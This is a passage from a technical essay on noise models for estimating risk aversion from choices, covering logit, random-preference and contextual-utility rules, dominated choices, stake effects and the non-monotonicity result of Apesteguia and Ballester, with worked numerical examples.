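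The estimate of ω moves because a higher λ magnifies every utility gap. To keep the prediction for x against $5 anywhere near 25%, the learner has to shrink the gap between those options by moving ω towards 0.19, the pair's indifference level. The $2.80 pair limits this shift because its indifference level is 0.5. As a result, ω falls by only about a tenth, even with a hundred obvious choices, and most of the error is in λ.

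Without the $2.80 pair, the learner can fit the remaining data arbitrarily closely by letting λ grow without limit while ω approaches 0.19. In the limit, it predicts that the person takes x over $5 a quarter of the time and never takes the $10, matching the data, but its estimate of ω is less than half the true value.

Someone who took x over $5 three times out of four would get the same estimate, though theirs would rise to reach it. With λ = 1, the two people could have coefficients of about 0.48 and 0.06, a substantial difference in caution, but the learner would estimate 0.19 for both. So when λ is free, obvious choices pull estimates towards the indifference levels of the observed trade-offs. This can make people look more or less risk averse, and it makes people with different attitudes look more alike.

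### How often people choose dominated options

All of this assumes that people rarely choose dominated options, which is true when the dominance is easy to see. In *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories* (Birnbaum and Navarrete, 1998), 100 undergraduates were given twelve pairs of gambles. The two gambles in each pair were identical except that one had a better prize, or a better chance of the better prize. Participants chose the dominated gamble 4% of the time, or 4.7% when the results include four people who were excluded for failing more than two of these checks. In *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance* (Bruner, 2007), participants were paid according to their choices, and 97.2% of them respected dominance in the questions that checked for it.

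*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) compared several noise models in an experiment that posed each problem twice. The strong-utility model predicted more choices of dominated options than participants made, and the random-preference model couldn't account for the few they did make.

People do much worse when the dominance is hard to see. The same 100 undergraduates also faced four pairs that Birnbaum and Navarrete had designed to disguise it, and they chose the dominated gamble 70% of the time. Each pair was built from a simple gamble, such as a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96. Birnbaum and Navarrete made a better version by splitting the $12 branch in half and raising one half to $14. They made a worse version by splitting a 5% piece off the $96 branch and lowering it to $90. In the resulting pair, shown in the middle column below,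 73 of the 100 students preferred the worse gamble.

| Gamble | Three branches | The same gamble in four branches |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 5% $12, 5% $14, 90% $96 | 5% $12, 5% $14, 5% $96, 85% $96 |
| Dominated | 10% $12, 5% $90, 85% $96 | 5% $12, 5% $12, 5% $90, 85% $96 |

In the three-branch form, the dominated gamble has two attractive prizes and one poor one, and the dominant gamble has one attractive prize and two poor ones. Birnbaum's explanation is that people give a branch more weight when it is split, so splitting the good branch makes a gamble more appealing and splitting the bad branch makes it less so. With parameters from earlier data, his model gives a value of $63.10 for the dominated gamble and $45.80 for the dominant one.

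The right-hand column contains the same chances of the same prizes, but each branch of the dominant gamble is at least as good as the one below it. In this form the model assigns a value of $53.10 to the dominant gamble and $51.40 to the other. *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory* (Birnbaum, 2004) tested both forms in four studies with 3,440 participants, using text, pie charts, counts of tickets and lists of prizes. In all twelve conditions, a majority chose the dominated gamble in the three-branch form and the dominant one in the four-branch form.

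Bruner objects that the gambles were hypothetical and fairly complicated, so participants had little reason to evaluate them carefully. Weak incentives may well have led to more mistakes, but they don't easily explain an error rate of 70%, because, as Birnbaum and Navarrete point out, someone who guesses is right half the time. In their experiment, 41 people chose the dominated gamble all four times, when we would expect about six to do so by guessing. The same people also did very well on the transparent pairs, with the same incentives. The effect therefore seems real, but its size is less certain when money is at stake.

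None of the three noise rules can represent this reversal. Splitting a branch leaves a gamble's expected utility unchanged, so each rule gives the two forms identical choice probabilities. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible framework, in which a person receives an imperfect signal of each option's value, and the signal's quality can change while the options stay the same. For example, a payoff written as a single number is likely to be clearer than the same payoff written as a sum of positive and negative numbers. The paper also proves that less random choices do not always mean better understanding, although the two go together in some restricted classes of model, including logit.

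### Hidden dominance and the logit rule

In the hidden-dominance results, people choose the dominated gamble more than 50% of the time, and this is the feature the logit rule has the most trouble explaining. A dominated gamble always has the lower expected utility, so the rule can never predict that people choose it more than half the time. The closest it can get is a rate of about 50%, either by setting λ to zero or by using a value of ω that nearly eliminates the utility gap.

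With λ fixed at 1, the learner can only adjust ω. The rule predicts that people choose the dominated three-branch gamble 40% of the time at ω = 0 and 49% of the time at ω = 0.5. If someone chooses it seven times out of ten because they misread the table of prizes, the learner favours ω = 0.5 over ω = 0 by about 2.4 to 1 and infers that they are cautious. If they had read the table correctly every time, the learner would have inferred that they were closer to risk neutral.

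Both values of ω predict something close to a coin toss here, so the evidence is weaker than in the $11 and $10 example, where ten choices gave odds of 11 to 1. Hidden dominance probably affects the estimate of ω less than the many easy choices people get right do. It affects the estimate of λ more, because a learner that pools mistakes caused by a confusing display with other choices will treat them as evidence that the person is generally unreliable.

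### Why a random-preference learner needs a tremble

Correct choices between $11 and $10 don't affect a random-preference learner's estimate of ω, but a single wrong one makes estimation impossible. No value of ω makes anyone prefer $10, so the model gives that choice a probability of zero. Because the probabilities of separate choices multiply, one accidental choice of $10 among a thousand sensible answers makes the likelihood zero at every ω. Maximum likelihood then can't favour any value of ω, and a Bayesian learner can't compute a posterior because it would have to divide zero by zero.

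The usual remedy is to add a tremble. Suppose that with probability τ the person stops paying attention and picks either option at random, and otherwise they choose as the model describes. The probability of choosing x becomes

P(x) = (1 − τ)·P₀(x) + τ/2,

where P₀(x) is the model's probability without the tremble. For a dominated option P₀ is zero, so the predicted rate of mistakes is τ/2 on every dominated pair. A τ of 8% reproduces the 4% that Birnbaum and Navarrete found for transparent dominance.

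Adding the same tremble to the logit rule doesn't fix its problem with obvious choices, because P₀ still contains an error rate of 27% or 42% that depends on ω. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, suggests also setting the probability of choosing a dominated option directly to τ/2 and using the logit formula only for real trade-offs. He argues that this makes psychological sense. Checking whether one option is at least as good in every respect takes little effort, so a sensible decision-maker would do it first and weigh utilities only if the check failed. Obvious choices then provide information about τ and have no direct effect on ω or λ.

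Wilcox suggests this in reply to Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, who regard the rarity of dominated choices as evidence for random preferences. He answers that any model with a tremble can match this rarity without an extra parameter, and that a model's success on dominated pairs is little evidence of how well it describes choices that involve a trade-off. He is convincing on both points, but he concedes that strong utility needs a special exception where random preference does not. An AI system that uses the logit formula for every choice does not make this exception.

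Hidden dominance is a problem for the tremble too. Even with τ at 100%, the predicted rate of mistakes is only 50%, short of the observed 70%. Wilcox acknowledges that mistakes on these pairs are far too common to be trembles, but notes that the evidence comes from experiments in which choices were hypothetical or had only a very small chance of counting.

Dominated choices can also affect the estimate of ω indirectly, through the tremble. Suppose a random-preference learner with λ = 1 is fitted to data from someone who makes mistakes on 4% of choices in twelve transparent pairs and 70% of choices in four disguised ones, with equal numbers of choices per pair. The overall rate is 20.5%, so the best-fitting τ is 41%. If this person also takes x over the sure $5 a quarter of the time, the learner attributes most of those risky choices to inattention. It infers that the person takes x only about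 8% of the time when paying attention, which gives an ω of about 2.7. With only the transparent pairs in the data, τ would be 8% and the same choices between x and $5 would give an ω of about 1.4.

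## What happens when choices come from different stakes and outcome ranges?

Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), the option a person prefers doesn't depend on the stakes, but under the logit rule the stakes affect how reliably they choose it. In this model, higher stakes make people more or less reliable depending on their risk aversion, so a learner can infer different risk attitudes from the same behaviour at different stakes.

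### How stakes change the utility gap

Multiplying every payoff by k changes each outcome's utility to

u(km) = (km)^(1−ω) / (1−ω) = k^(1−ω) · u(m).

The factor k^(1−ω) is the same for every outcome, so it comes out of the average and then out of the difference between the two options:

U(kx) − U(ky) = k^(1−ω) · [U(x) − U(y)].

At ω = 1, where utility is logarithmic, every outcome's utility instead shifts by the same amount, log k, so the gap stays the same.

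Multiplying the stakes by k therefore has the same effect on logit choices as replacing λ with λ·k^(1−ω). Higher stakes make choices less noisy when ω is below 1 and noisier when ω is above 1. The table shows the predicted chance of choosing gamble x (a 10% chance of $60, otherwise $1) over the sure $5 at λ = 1, as both options are scaled up together.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | Original stakes | 10 times the stakes | 100 times the stakes |
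|---|---|---|---|
| ω = 0.5 | 25% | 3% | About 1 in 75,000 |
| ω = 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| ω = 1.5 | 28% | 43% | 48% |

All three people prefer the sure amount in every column. But at 100 times the stakes, the first almost never gambles, while the third chooses almost at random between a sure $500 and a gamble with a 90% chance of paying $100. It's hard to think of a psychological reason why higher stakes should make moderately cautious people so precise and very cautious people so careless.

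Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, derive the same result for pairs of people. Two people with risk-aversion coefficients a and b, where a is higher, choose between a safe option and a mean-preserving spread of it. Multiplying the payoffs by k multiplies the ratio of the second person's utility gap to the first's by k^(a−b), which grows without limit as k rises. At high enough stakes, the rule can therefore predict that the less risk-averse person makes the safe choice more often.

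CARA utility has a similar problem when we add a positive amount c to every payoff instead of multiplying. This multiplies every utility gap by e^(−ωc), which is below 1 for anyone averse to risk. At λ = 1, the logit model predicts that a person with a CARA coefficient of 0.05 takes x over the sure $5 about 16% of the time. Adding $100 to every payoff doesn't change their preference, but it raises the prediction to 49.7%.

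The other two rules avoid both problems, just as they avoid any dependence on the unit of money. The indifference level stays the same, and in contextual utility the extra factor cancels, as here for CRRA:

k^(1−ω)[U(x) − U(y)] / (k^(1−ω)[u(60) − u(1)]) = [U(x) − U(y)] / [u(60) − u(1)].

Many researchers add noise to utility, but O'Donoghue and colleagues add it to the sum of money at which a person switches from one option to the other. Under CRRA, multiplying payoffs by k multiplies everyone's certainty equivalents by k, so with noise measured in money, the effect of stakes no longer depends on the risk-aversion parameter ω. But if the noise is the same number of dollars at all stakes, everyone's choices become far more precise as stakes rise. Choice probabilities are independent of stakes only if the noise grows in proportion to the payoffs.

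### The same behaviour at two stakes

Suppose a person takes the gamble 30% of the time, both at the original stakes and at 100 times those stakes. A logit learner with λ = 1 needs a utility gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the sure amount to explain this. At the original stakes, the gap is this size when ω is about 0.37. (A second, much higher coefficient also fits each set of choices, but we'll follow the lower one here.)

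At 100 times the stakes, a person with ω = 0.37 would have a utility gap of about 15.5 and would take the gamble roughly once in 5 million choices. To explain a rate of 30%, the learner needs a coefficient that makes the gap at the original stakes only about 0.02, because the higher stakes then multiply it by roughly 42 and bring it back to 0.85. Such a small gap occurs only near this pair's indifference level of 0.185, where the gap is zero, so the learner's estimate is 0.188.

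The two estimates, 0.37 and 0.19, imply noticeably different risk attitudes. At the higher stakes, someone with a coefficient of 0.37 values the gamble at about $354, while someone with a coefficient of 0.19 values it at about $497.

The estimate also changes with the stakes for a second person who takes the gamble 70% of the time at both stakes. The learner estimates an ω of about 0.09 from the small bets and 0.18 from the large ones. The two people therefore look clearly different on the small bets but almost identical on the large ones. As the stakes rise, the lower estimate approaches 0.185 however often the person takes the gamble, provided that they sometimes make each choice. The estimate at high stakes therefore depends mostly on which gambles were offered.

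The other two rules each give the same estimate at both stakes. If we set their λ as before, to match the logit rule for a person with ω = 0.5 on the original pair, a frequency of 30% implies an ω of about 0.42 under random preferences and 0.43 under contextual utility.

A logit learner that pools both sets of choices and fits λ makes a different error. It can match a 30% gambling rate at both stakes only if k^(1−ω) equals 1, which requires ω = 1, with λ at about 0.71. It therefore infers logarithmic utility because the person's consistency doesn't change with stakes. It can't match the person who gambles 70% of the time at both stakes, because anyone with ω = 1 prefers the sure amount.

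### Five ways to write the same utility function

One might hope to solve the problem by choosing a better scale for utility. Wilcox examines five versions of CRRA utility that represent the same preferences:

- The basic version is the formula used so far, m^(1−ω)/(1−ω).
- The power version leaves out the division by 1−ω.
- The unit-range version rescales utility so that the best and worst payoffs in the whole experiment are always one unit apart.
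- The minimum-unit version does the same for the two smallest payoffs.
- The logarithmic version takes the logarithm of each option's expected utility before subtracting.

Suppose a learner's data contain the original pair and the same pair at 100 times the stakes, so payoffs run from $1 to $6,000. To compare the five versions, we keep λ = 1 for the basic one and set λ for each of the others so that all five make the same prediction, about 25%, for a person with ω = 0.5 at the original stakes. The learner then uses each version with its λ for a new person, who takes the gamble 30% of the time at both stakes.

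| Version of CRRA utility | ω from the original stakes | ω from 100 times the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Power | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Unit range | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Minimum unit | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Logarithmic | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Even at the original stakes, the estimates range from 0.30 to 0.47, although the behaviour and preferences are the same in every row. The versions match for people with ω = 0.5 because we set them to. For any other coefficient, they imply different amounts of noise, so using one person's λ for someone else gives results that depend on the version.

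At the higher stakes, the first four versions give estimates near the indifference level. Rescaling to a unit range doesn't help much because the range is fixed for the whole dataset, so larger payoffs still produce larger gaps. The logarithmic version gives the same estimate at both stakes because the logarithm turns the factor k^(1−ω) into an added constant, which cancels. But it needs positive utilities, so with these formulas it works only for ω below 1.

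Wilcox found a related problem when he applied the five versions to pairs from an experiment by Hey with payoffs of £0, £50, £100 and £150. In one pair, the safer option gave a 7/8 chance of the middle payoff and a 1/8 chance of the top one. The riskier option had the same average but larger chances of the lowest and highest payoffs. When the payoffs were £0, £50 and £100, the utility gap in favour of the safer option grew steadily with ω under the unit-range and minimum-unit versions, as it should. When they were £50, £100 and £150, with the same probabilities, the gap did not grow steadily under any of the five versions. A scale that suits one set of payoffs can therefore fail on another, so Wilcox proposed a scale that changes with the payoffs on offer.

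### Why divide by the range of outcomes?

Wilcox's argument starts from what "more risk averse" means in expected-utility theory. A theorem by the economist John Pratt implies that, for any three payoffs z₁ < z₂ < z₃, a more risk-averse person has a higher value of

[u(z₂) − u(z₁)] / [u(z₃) − u(z₁)].

This ratio measures how far up the utility range the middle payoff lies. For a very cautious person, going from the worst payoff to the middle one provides most of the benefit, and going from the middle to the best adds little.

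The theorem does not rank the differences u(z₂) − u(z₁) themselves. The payoffs $1, $5 and $60 from the running example show why.

| ω | u(5) − u(1), in dollars | u(5) − u(1), in hundreds of dollars | Ratio to u(60) − u(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.81 |

As risk aversion (ω) rises, the utility difference falls if we measure money in dollars but rises if we measure it in hundreds of dollars. The ratio rises in both cases, so it makes sense to base choice probabilities on the ratio if they are meant to reflect risk aversion.

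Contextual utility does this by setting the worst payoff in each pair to 0 and the best to 1. On this scale, gamble x is always worth 0.1, its chance of paying $60, and the sure $5 is worth the ratio in the last column. The predicted choice depends on the value of the sure $5 minus the value of the gamble, which is −0.03 for a risk-neutral person and 0.71 for someone with ω = 2.

Pratt's theorem supports using some ratio, but not this one in particular. Dividing by the difference between the two lowest payoffs in each pair would also put people in the right order on three-outcome pairs like Hey's. The case for using the whole range comes from the perception experiments with tones, where the relevant range was usually that of all the stimuli a person had met. Contextual utility instead uses only the payoffs in the current pair. Wilcox acknowledges this change, but the older experiments don't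 justify it.

Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, also arrives at the contextual rule, but starts from assumptions about choice probabilities. He shows that the logit formula follows from a few such assumptions, one of which is that the odds between two options don't depend on the utilities of other options. In the evidence he reviews, choices in typical experiments seem to violate this assumption, and relaxing it gives a contextual form of logit.

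The choice of rule also affects how we interpret mistakes in the laboratory. Some economists attribute these mistakes to small stakes and expect people to make fewer when more money is involved. Bruner (2008) points out that strong utility predicts this improvement but contextual utility does not. With CRRA utility, even the logit rule predicts the improvement only for people with ω below 1.

### Evidence on noise and payoff range

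Khaw, Li and Woodford (2020) ran the most direct test in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. They gave each of 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger prize. The sure amount took six values from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times as large. The same ratios recurred at each level, so Khaw and colleagues could check whether people chose differently when only the stakes changed.

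Under the logit rule with ω = 0.5, choices at the highest of the six levels should have been about 2.4 times as precise as at the lowest. But the choice curves for the six levels nearly coincided when plotted against the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, although the curve for $31.40 was somewhat out of line. After a penalty for extra parameters, a single curve also fitted better than six separate ones, both for the pooled data and with separate parameters for each person.

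This is good evidence against constant noise in utility, at least for small bets. It doesn't show that noise depends on the range rather than the size of the payoffs, because multiplying all payoffs by k also multiplies the range by k. Khaw and colleagues instead propose that people represent sums of money imprecisely, with errors proportional to the amounts, and that this imprecision causes both the inconsistency and the apparent risk aversion.

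*Endogenous precision of the number sense* (Prat-Carrabin and Woodford, 2026) varied the range of numbers while keeping their average fixed. In one task, 36 people estimated the number of dots in a briefly shown cloud. When there were 60 dots, the standard deviation of their answers was 4.2 if the clouds in that part of the experiment contained 50 to 70 dots, and 8.4 if they contained 30 to 90. In another task, people saw five red and five blue numbers and chose the colour with the higher average. They chose red 90% of the time when its average was higher by 7 if the numbers ran from 35 to 65, and by 12.6 if they ran from 10 to 90.

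So noise grows with range, but less than proportionally. It grew roughly with the square root of the range in the first task and with its 3/4 power in the second. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford also found a less-than-proportional increase in existing data on risky choices. If the 3/4 power also applied to utility ranges, which is a considerable extrapolation, a person with ω = 0.5 would become about 1.8 times as precise at 100 times the stakes. Precision would increase tenfold under the logit rule and stay the same under contextual utility, so contextual utility would be much closer.

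Such an effect may also have a biological basis. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, a study of monkeys choosing between juices, reports that neurons respond less steeply to value when the range of values on offer is wider. Its theory predicts that choices then become less sensitive to a given difference in value.

Other evidence comes from how well noise models predict choices. Wilcox used data from an experiment by Hey and Orme in which 80 people chose between gambles on £0, £10, £20 and £30. The same probabilities appeared with different sets of payoffs. People chose the safer gamble 76% of the time in two sets that included £0, but only 38% of the time when the payoffs were £10, £20 and £30. Wilcox fitted contextual utility and strong utility to the first two sets and used them to predict choices in the third. Contextual utility predicted significantly better.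 In a later experiment, Wilcox (2015) found that three models with context-dependent noise all predicted new choices better than the simple logit.

The noise assumption also changes the estimated risk attitude in real data. In *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk*, Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) gave Greek students ten choices between a safer pair of prizes (€2 or €1.60) and a riskier pair (€3.85 or €0.10), with the chance of the better prize rising from 10% to 100%. The students also made the same ten choices with all prizes multiplied by five. With constant noise in utility, the estimated CRRA coefficient was 0.68. With contextual utility, it was 0.58, and the model fitted better.

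This difference probably comes mostly from combining the two stake levels. When every pair has the same best and worst payoffs, and the learner fits a single ω and λ, the two rules are equivalent and give the same ω. The direction of the difference also fits the earlier calculation, in which a logit learner with a free λ moved its estimate of ω towards 1 because noise did not fall at higher stakes.

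Stakes can change people's preferences as well as their noise. When they do, no adjustment for range will make the estimates agree. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) reports an experiment on willingness to pay for lotteries, in which stake size affected both how much people deviated from risk neutrality and in which direction. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* (De Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 people chose between 5 to 28 Swiss francs for sure and a 55% chance of a larger sum, with the options shown one after the other. When the gamble came first, people were on average slightly risk seeking at the lowest stakes and clearly risk averse at the highest. De Hollander and colleagues attribute this to people remembering small sums as larger than they were and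 large sums as smaller. A learner that assumes CRRA utility would misinterpret such a shift under any of the three noise rules.

### From small bets to savings and medical choices

People often measure risk attitudes to predict choices in a different setting. *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2014) mentions pension plans and drug prescriptions among the decisions for which understanding risk attitudes matters. An AI system might ask a user about a few small hypothetical bets and then help with these decisions, which means applying the same λ to much higher stakes or to outcomes other than money.

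Suppose the system has learned λ = 1 from hypothetical bets like the standing example and now observes how the user invests their savings. The user chooses between a sure $50,000 and a 10% chance of $600,000 with $10,000 otherwise, which is the original pair multiplied by 10,000. The logit rule predicts that they will take the sure amount practically always if ω = 0.5, but 50.2% of the time if ω = 1.5.

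If a learner starts with equal weight on these two values and then sees the user take the sure $50,000 in ten such choices, it becomes 99.9% confident in the lower one. It infers from ten cautious choices that the user is the less cautious type. The error comes from using carelessness in choices about $5 to predict how a very risk-averse person would handle their savings.

Large stakes also make the learner overreact to mistakes. If it is nearly certain that ω = 0.5 but gives a small weight to ω = 0.1, a single choice of the gamble makes it switch to favoring ω = 0.1, because the logit rule assigns that choice almost zero probability at ω = 0.5. But the user might have clicked the wrong button. Adding a tremble would reduce the effect of such mistakes, but it would not correct the prediction for ω = 1.5.

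For medical choices, a logit learner's predictions also depend on the unit of time. Suppose one treatment gives a patient five more years of life for certain, and another gives an even chance of one year or eleven. If the patient has CRRA utility over years of life with ω = 0.5, a logit learner with λ = 1 predicts that they will choose the riskier treatment 46% of the time. If survival is measured in months instead, the prediction is 37%, and if it is measured in days, 5%. A λ learned from dollar bets doesn't determine which unit to use.

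Contextual utility with λ = 13.5, the value from the standing example, predicts 39% whatever the unit, so the prediction no longer depends on an arbitrary choice. But the system still has to assume that the user would choose between treatments with the same relative precision as between hypothetical bets of a few dollars. People may well think harder about their health, or find the decision more difficult, and the system would need data on treatment choices to find out.

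## Does the logit rule give more risk-averse people a higher chance of choosing safely?

As risk aversion rises from zero, the logit rule predicts more safe choices, but only up to a certain coefficient. Beyond it, the rule predicts that more risk-averse people are more likely to gamble. The table shows this for gamble x (a 10% chance of $60, otherwise $1) against the sure $5, with CRRA utility and λ = 1.

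| Risk-aversion coefficient ω | Certainty equivalent of x | Utility gap U(x) − U(y) | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | −1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 1 | $1.51 | −1.20 | 23% |
| 2 | $1.11 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 3 | $1.05 | −0.43 | 39% |
| 5 | $1.03 | −0.22 | 44% |

Each person values the gamble less than the person above does, so each has a stronger reason to take the $5. But the predicted chance of gambling falls to a low of 22% and then rises back towards 50%. Someone with ω = 5 values the gamble at $1.03, yet under the logit rule they would still choose it over $5 nearly half the time.

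Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair in which one gamble is riskier than the other and neither dominates. "Riskier" here means that people with low risk-aversion coefficients prefer it and people with high ones don't. With CRRA or CARA utility, each such pair has a turning point, a coefficient above which the chance of choosing the riskier gamble keeps rising as the coefficient increases. For x against $5, the turning point is about 0.75 under CRRA and 0.11 under CARA.

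The theorem holds for any model that adds independent random shocks from the same continuous distribution to the options' expected utilities, so replacing the logit model's Gumbel shocks with normal ones doesn't remove the problem. Wilcox had found the problem earlier, but only for the logit rule and for mean-preserving spreads with three possible payoffs.

### Why the utility gap closes

Because the chance of gambling depends only on the gap U(x) − U(y), it falls steadily with ω only if the gap does too.

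Under CRRA, the utility of any payoff of at least $1 approaches zero as ω grows. At ω = 2, $1 has a utility of −1 and $60 has a utility of −1/60. At ω = 3, these are −1/2 and −1/7,200. The expected utilities of both options therefore approach zero, and so does the gap between them (risky minus safe). This gap is negative for anyone who prefers the safe option, so it must eventually rise toward zero as ω grows. The same argument works for CARA, where no payoff's utility can exceed 1/ω.

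This shows that the gap must rise somewhere. To show that it keeps rising, Apesteguia and Ballester look at how quickly the utility of each payoff falls as ω increases:

v(m) = −∂u(m)/∂ω.

Since v is higher for larger payoffs, we can treat it as the utility function of an imaginary second person. The gap rises with ω exactly when this second person prefers the safe option. Under CRRA, their relative risk aversion at a payoff of m is ω − 1/log m, which is a little lower than ω but rises with it. Once ω is high enough, the second person therefore prefers the safe option, and they still prefer it at every higher ω. The turning point is the value of ω at which they are indifferent between the two options.

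The argument needs every payoff to be at least one unit of money, so the result again depends on the unit. If we enter the payoffs in hundreds of dollars, the lowest becomes 0.01, and its utility tends to minus infinity instead of zero as ω rises. The chance of choosing x at λ = 1 then falls from 50.5% at ω = 0 to 47% at ω = 0.5, 23% at ω = 1 and about 1 in 11,000 at ω = 1.5. More risk-averse people are now less likely to choose x, as they should be, but a risk-neutral person chooses almost at random. Keffert and Schweizer make the underlying point that the limit of the utilities depends on how we write the utility function and has no meaningful relation to what extremely cautious people prefer.

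### Can a better utility scale fix the order?

In *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, Apesteguia and Ballester prove that no scale puts people in the right order for every gamble. If two people maximise expected utility with the same noise, and one is strictly more risk averse than the other, there are always gambles that the more risk-averse person is more likely to take.

The logit rule cannot give the more cautious of two people a higher chance of choosing safely in every choice. Let w(m) be the cautious person's utility for a payoff m minus the other person's utility for it. The cautious person takes a gamble less often than the other only if the average of w over the gamble's payoffs is lower than w at the sure amount. For a gamble with two payoffs, this average lies between w at the low payoff and w at the high one. Unless those two values are equal, w is below the average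 at one of the payoffs, and if the sure amount is close enough to that payoff, the cautious person takes the gamble more often. The two values are equal for every gamble only if w is constant, and then the two people have identical preferences.

For people with ω = 2 and ω = 0.5, the average of w over gamble x is −4.25, and w is below this average for sure amounts above about $4. When the alternative is a sure $3, the more cautious person (ω = 2) gambles less often, 36% of the time compared with 47%. When it is a sure $5, the more cautious person gambles more often, 33% of the time compared with 25%.

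Moving away from expected utility doesn't necessarily help. Apesteguia and Ballester extend the result to models that distort probabilities, such as cumulative prospect theory, if the two gambles have different worst payoffs. Mean-variance utility, which subtracts ω times the variance from the average payoff, doesn't have this problem because it is linear in the risk parameter, like Buchanan and Foster's utility.

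### Two risk attitudes for one set of choices

Suppose a person chooses the gamble x over the sure $5 on 33% of occasions. At λ = 1, the logit rule fits this rate perfectly with either ω ≈ 0.32 or ω = 2. A person with ω ≈ 0.32 values the gamble at about $3.90, while a person with ω = 2 values it at $1.11. Every gambling rate between 22% and 50% has two such solutions. A maximum-likelihood program will report one of them, and which one may depend on where its search began.

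The learner can also rank people in the wrong order. Someone with ω = 0.5 takes the gamble 25% of the time, and someone with ω = 2 takes it 33%. If the learner always reports the lower solution, it correctly estimates 0.5 for the first person but estimates 0.32 for the second.

Choices between a second pair of options will often show which of the two solutions is correct. If the alternative to x were a sure $3, someone with ω = 0.32 would choose x 64% of the time and someone with ω = 2 would choose it 36% of the time, so a few dozen choices should be enough to tell them apart. The ambiguity is most serious when a learner sees the same decision over and over, as in Keffert and Schweizer's example of field data in which many people choose between the same two insurance contracts.

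### The most cautious estimate the rule can return

If someone gambles only 5% of the time, the logit rule with λ = 1 needs a utility gap of −2.94 to match that rate. The gap for this pair never goes below −1.27, so no coefficient fits. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the closest one, which is the turning point at 0.75, and the fitted model predicts 22 gambles in every 100 choices. Someone who never gambles gets the same estimate, however cautious they are.

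A higher λ allows lower gambling rates, with a minimum of about 5% at λ = 2.3. But λ multiplies the gap by the same number at every ω, so it doesn't move the turning point. On this pair, a person who never gambles therefore gets an estimate of 0.75 at any λ. Researchers disagree about how much this matters when a learner fits λ and ω together using many pairs. Conte and Hey (2026) argue in *REDRUM* that non-monotonicity distorts estimates only under restrictive assumptions about the noise.

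The turning point also depends on the stakes. If we multiply all payoffs by 10, it falls from 0.75 to 0.42. At 100 times the original stakes it is 0.34, and at 10,000 times, 0.27. A logit learner gives these estimates to someone who always takes the sure amount, so the more money a person refuses to gamble with, the less cautious they appear. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the turning point approaches the pair's indifference level, here 0.19, as stakes grow. This happens because the imaginary second person's risk aversion differs from ω by 1/log m, which shrinks as payoffs increase, so they end up indifferent at the same coefficient as everyone else.

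Apesteguia and Ballester conclude that at very high stakes, the estimate for anyone who chooses the safe option more than half the time can't be above the indifference level. This is true of someone who never gambles, but slightly too strong in general. At 100 times the stakes, the rule can produce gambling rates below one in a million, so it can fit a person who gambles 5% of the time. It does so at ω ≈ 0.20, which is close to the indifference level, and at ω ≈ 0.82, which is well above it.

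Raising the sure amount also lowers the turning point. The next table shows this with the same gamble x and λ = 1.

| Sure amount | Indifference level | Turning point | Lowest possible chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.46 | 1.17 | 33% |
| $5 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 22% |
| $10 | −0.26 | 0.18 | 3% |

The last row is the most worrying. A sure $10 is more than the gamble pays on average, so nobody who dislikes risk should find the choice difficult. Yet the rule predicts that a person with ω = 0.5 will take the gamble 5% of the time and a person with ω = 2 will take it 31% of the time. For a choice this easy, nearly all risk-averse people are above the turning point, where the rule gives more risk-averse people a lower chance of choosing safely.

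Experiments often include such questions. Apesteguia and Ballester calculated CRRA turning points for 36 pairs of gambles from a study of 253 Danish adults. In one block of questions, the riskier gamble paid 3,850 or 100 kroner and the safer one paid 2,000 or 1,600. Both gambles had the same chance of paying the better prize, and that chance rose from question to question. These are the turning points for some of those questions and for the corresponding questions in another block, where the riskier gamble paid 4,500 or 50 kroner and the safer one paid 2,500 or 1,000.

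| Chance of the better prize | 3,850 or 100 against 2,000 or 1,600 | 4,500 or 50 against 2,500 or 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.58 | −0.61 |
| 30% | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1.52 | 1.36 |

When the better prize is unlikely, the safer gamble is far more attractive and the turning point is low. In 13 of the 36 pairs, the turning point is below zero, so the rule predicts that among risk-averse people, those who are more risk-averse will choose the riskier gamble more often. In 23 of the 36 pairs, it is below 0.7, roughly the risk-aversion coefficient that Apesteguia and Ballester estimate for a typical participant. The problem therefore arises for ordinary people at the stakes typically used in experiments.

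Using many pairs at once softens this limit, because their turning points differ, but doesn't remove it. If someone always chooses the safer gamble, each choice becomes less probable as ω rises above that pair's turning point. So at a fixed λ, the estimate of ω can't be higher than the highest turning point among the pairs, which is 2.34 for the Danish pairs.

### What a Bayesian learner ends up believing

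A Bayesian learner's posterior should at least show that two coefficients fit equally well. Suppose the learner starts with equal weight on all values of ω from 0 to 3, uses the logit rule with λ = 1, and is given data in which someone chose x over $5 33 times out of 100. Its posterior has two peaks of equal height, at about 0.32 and 2.

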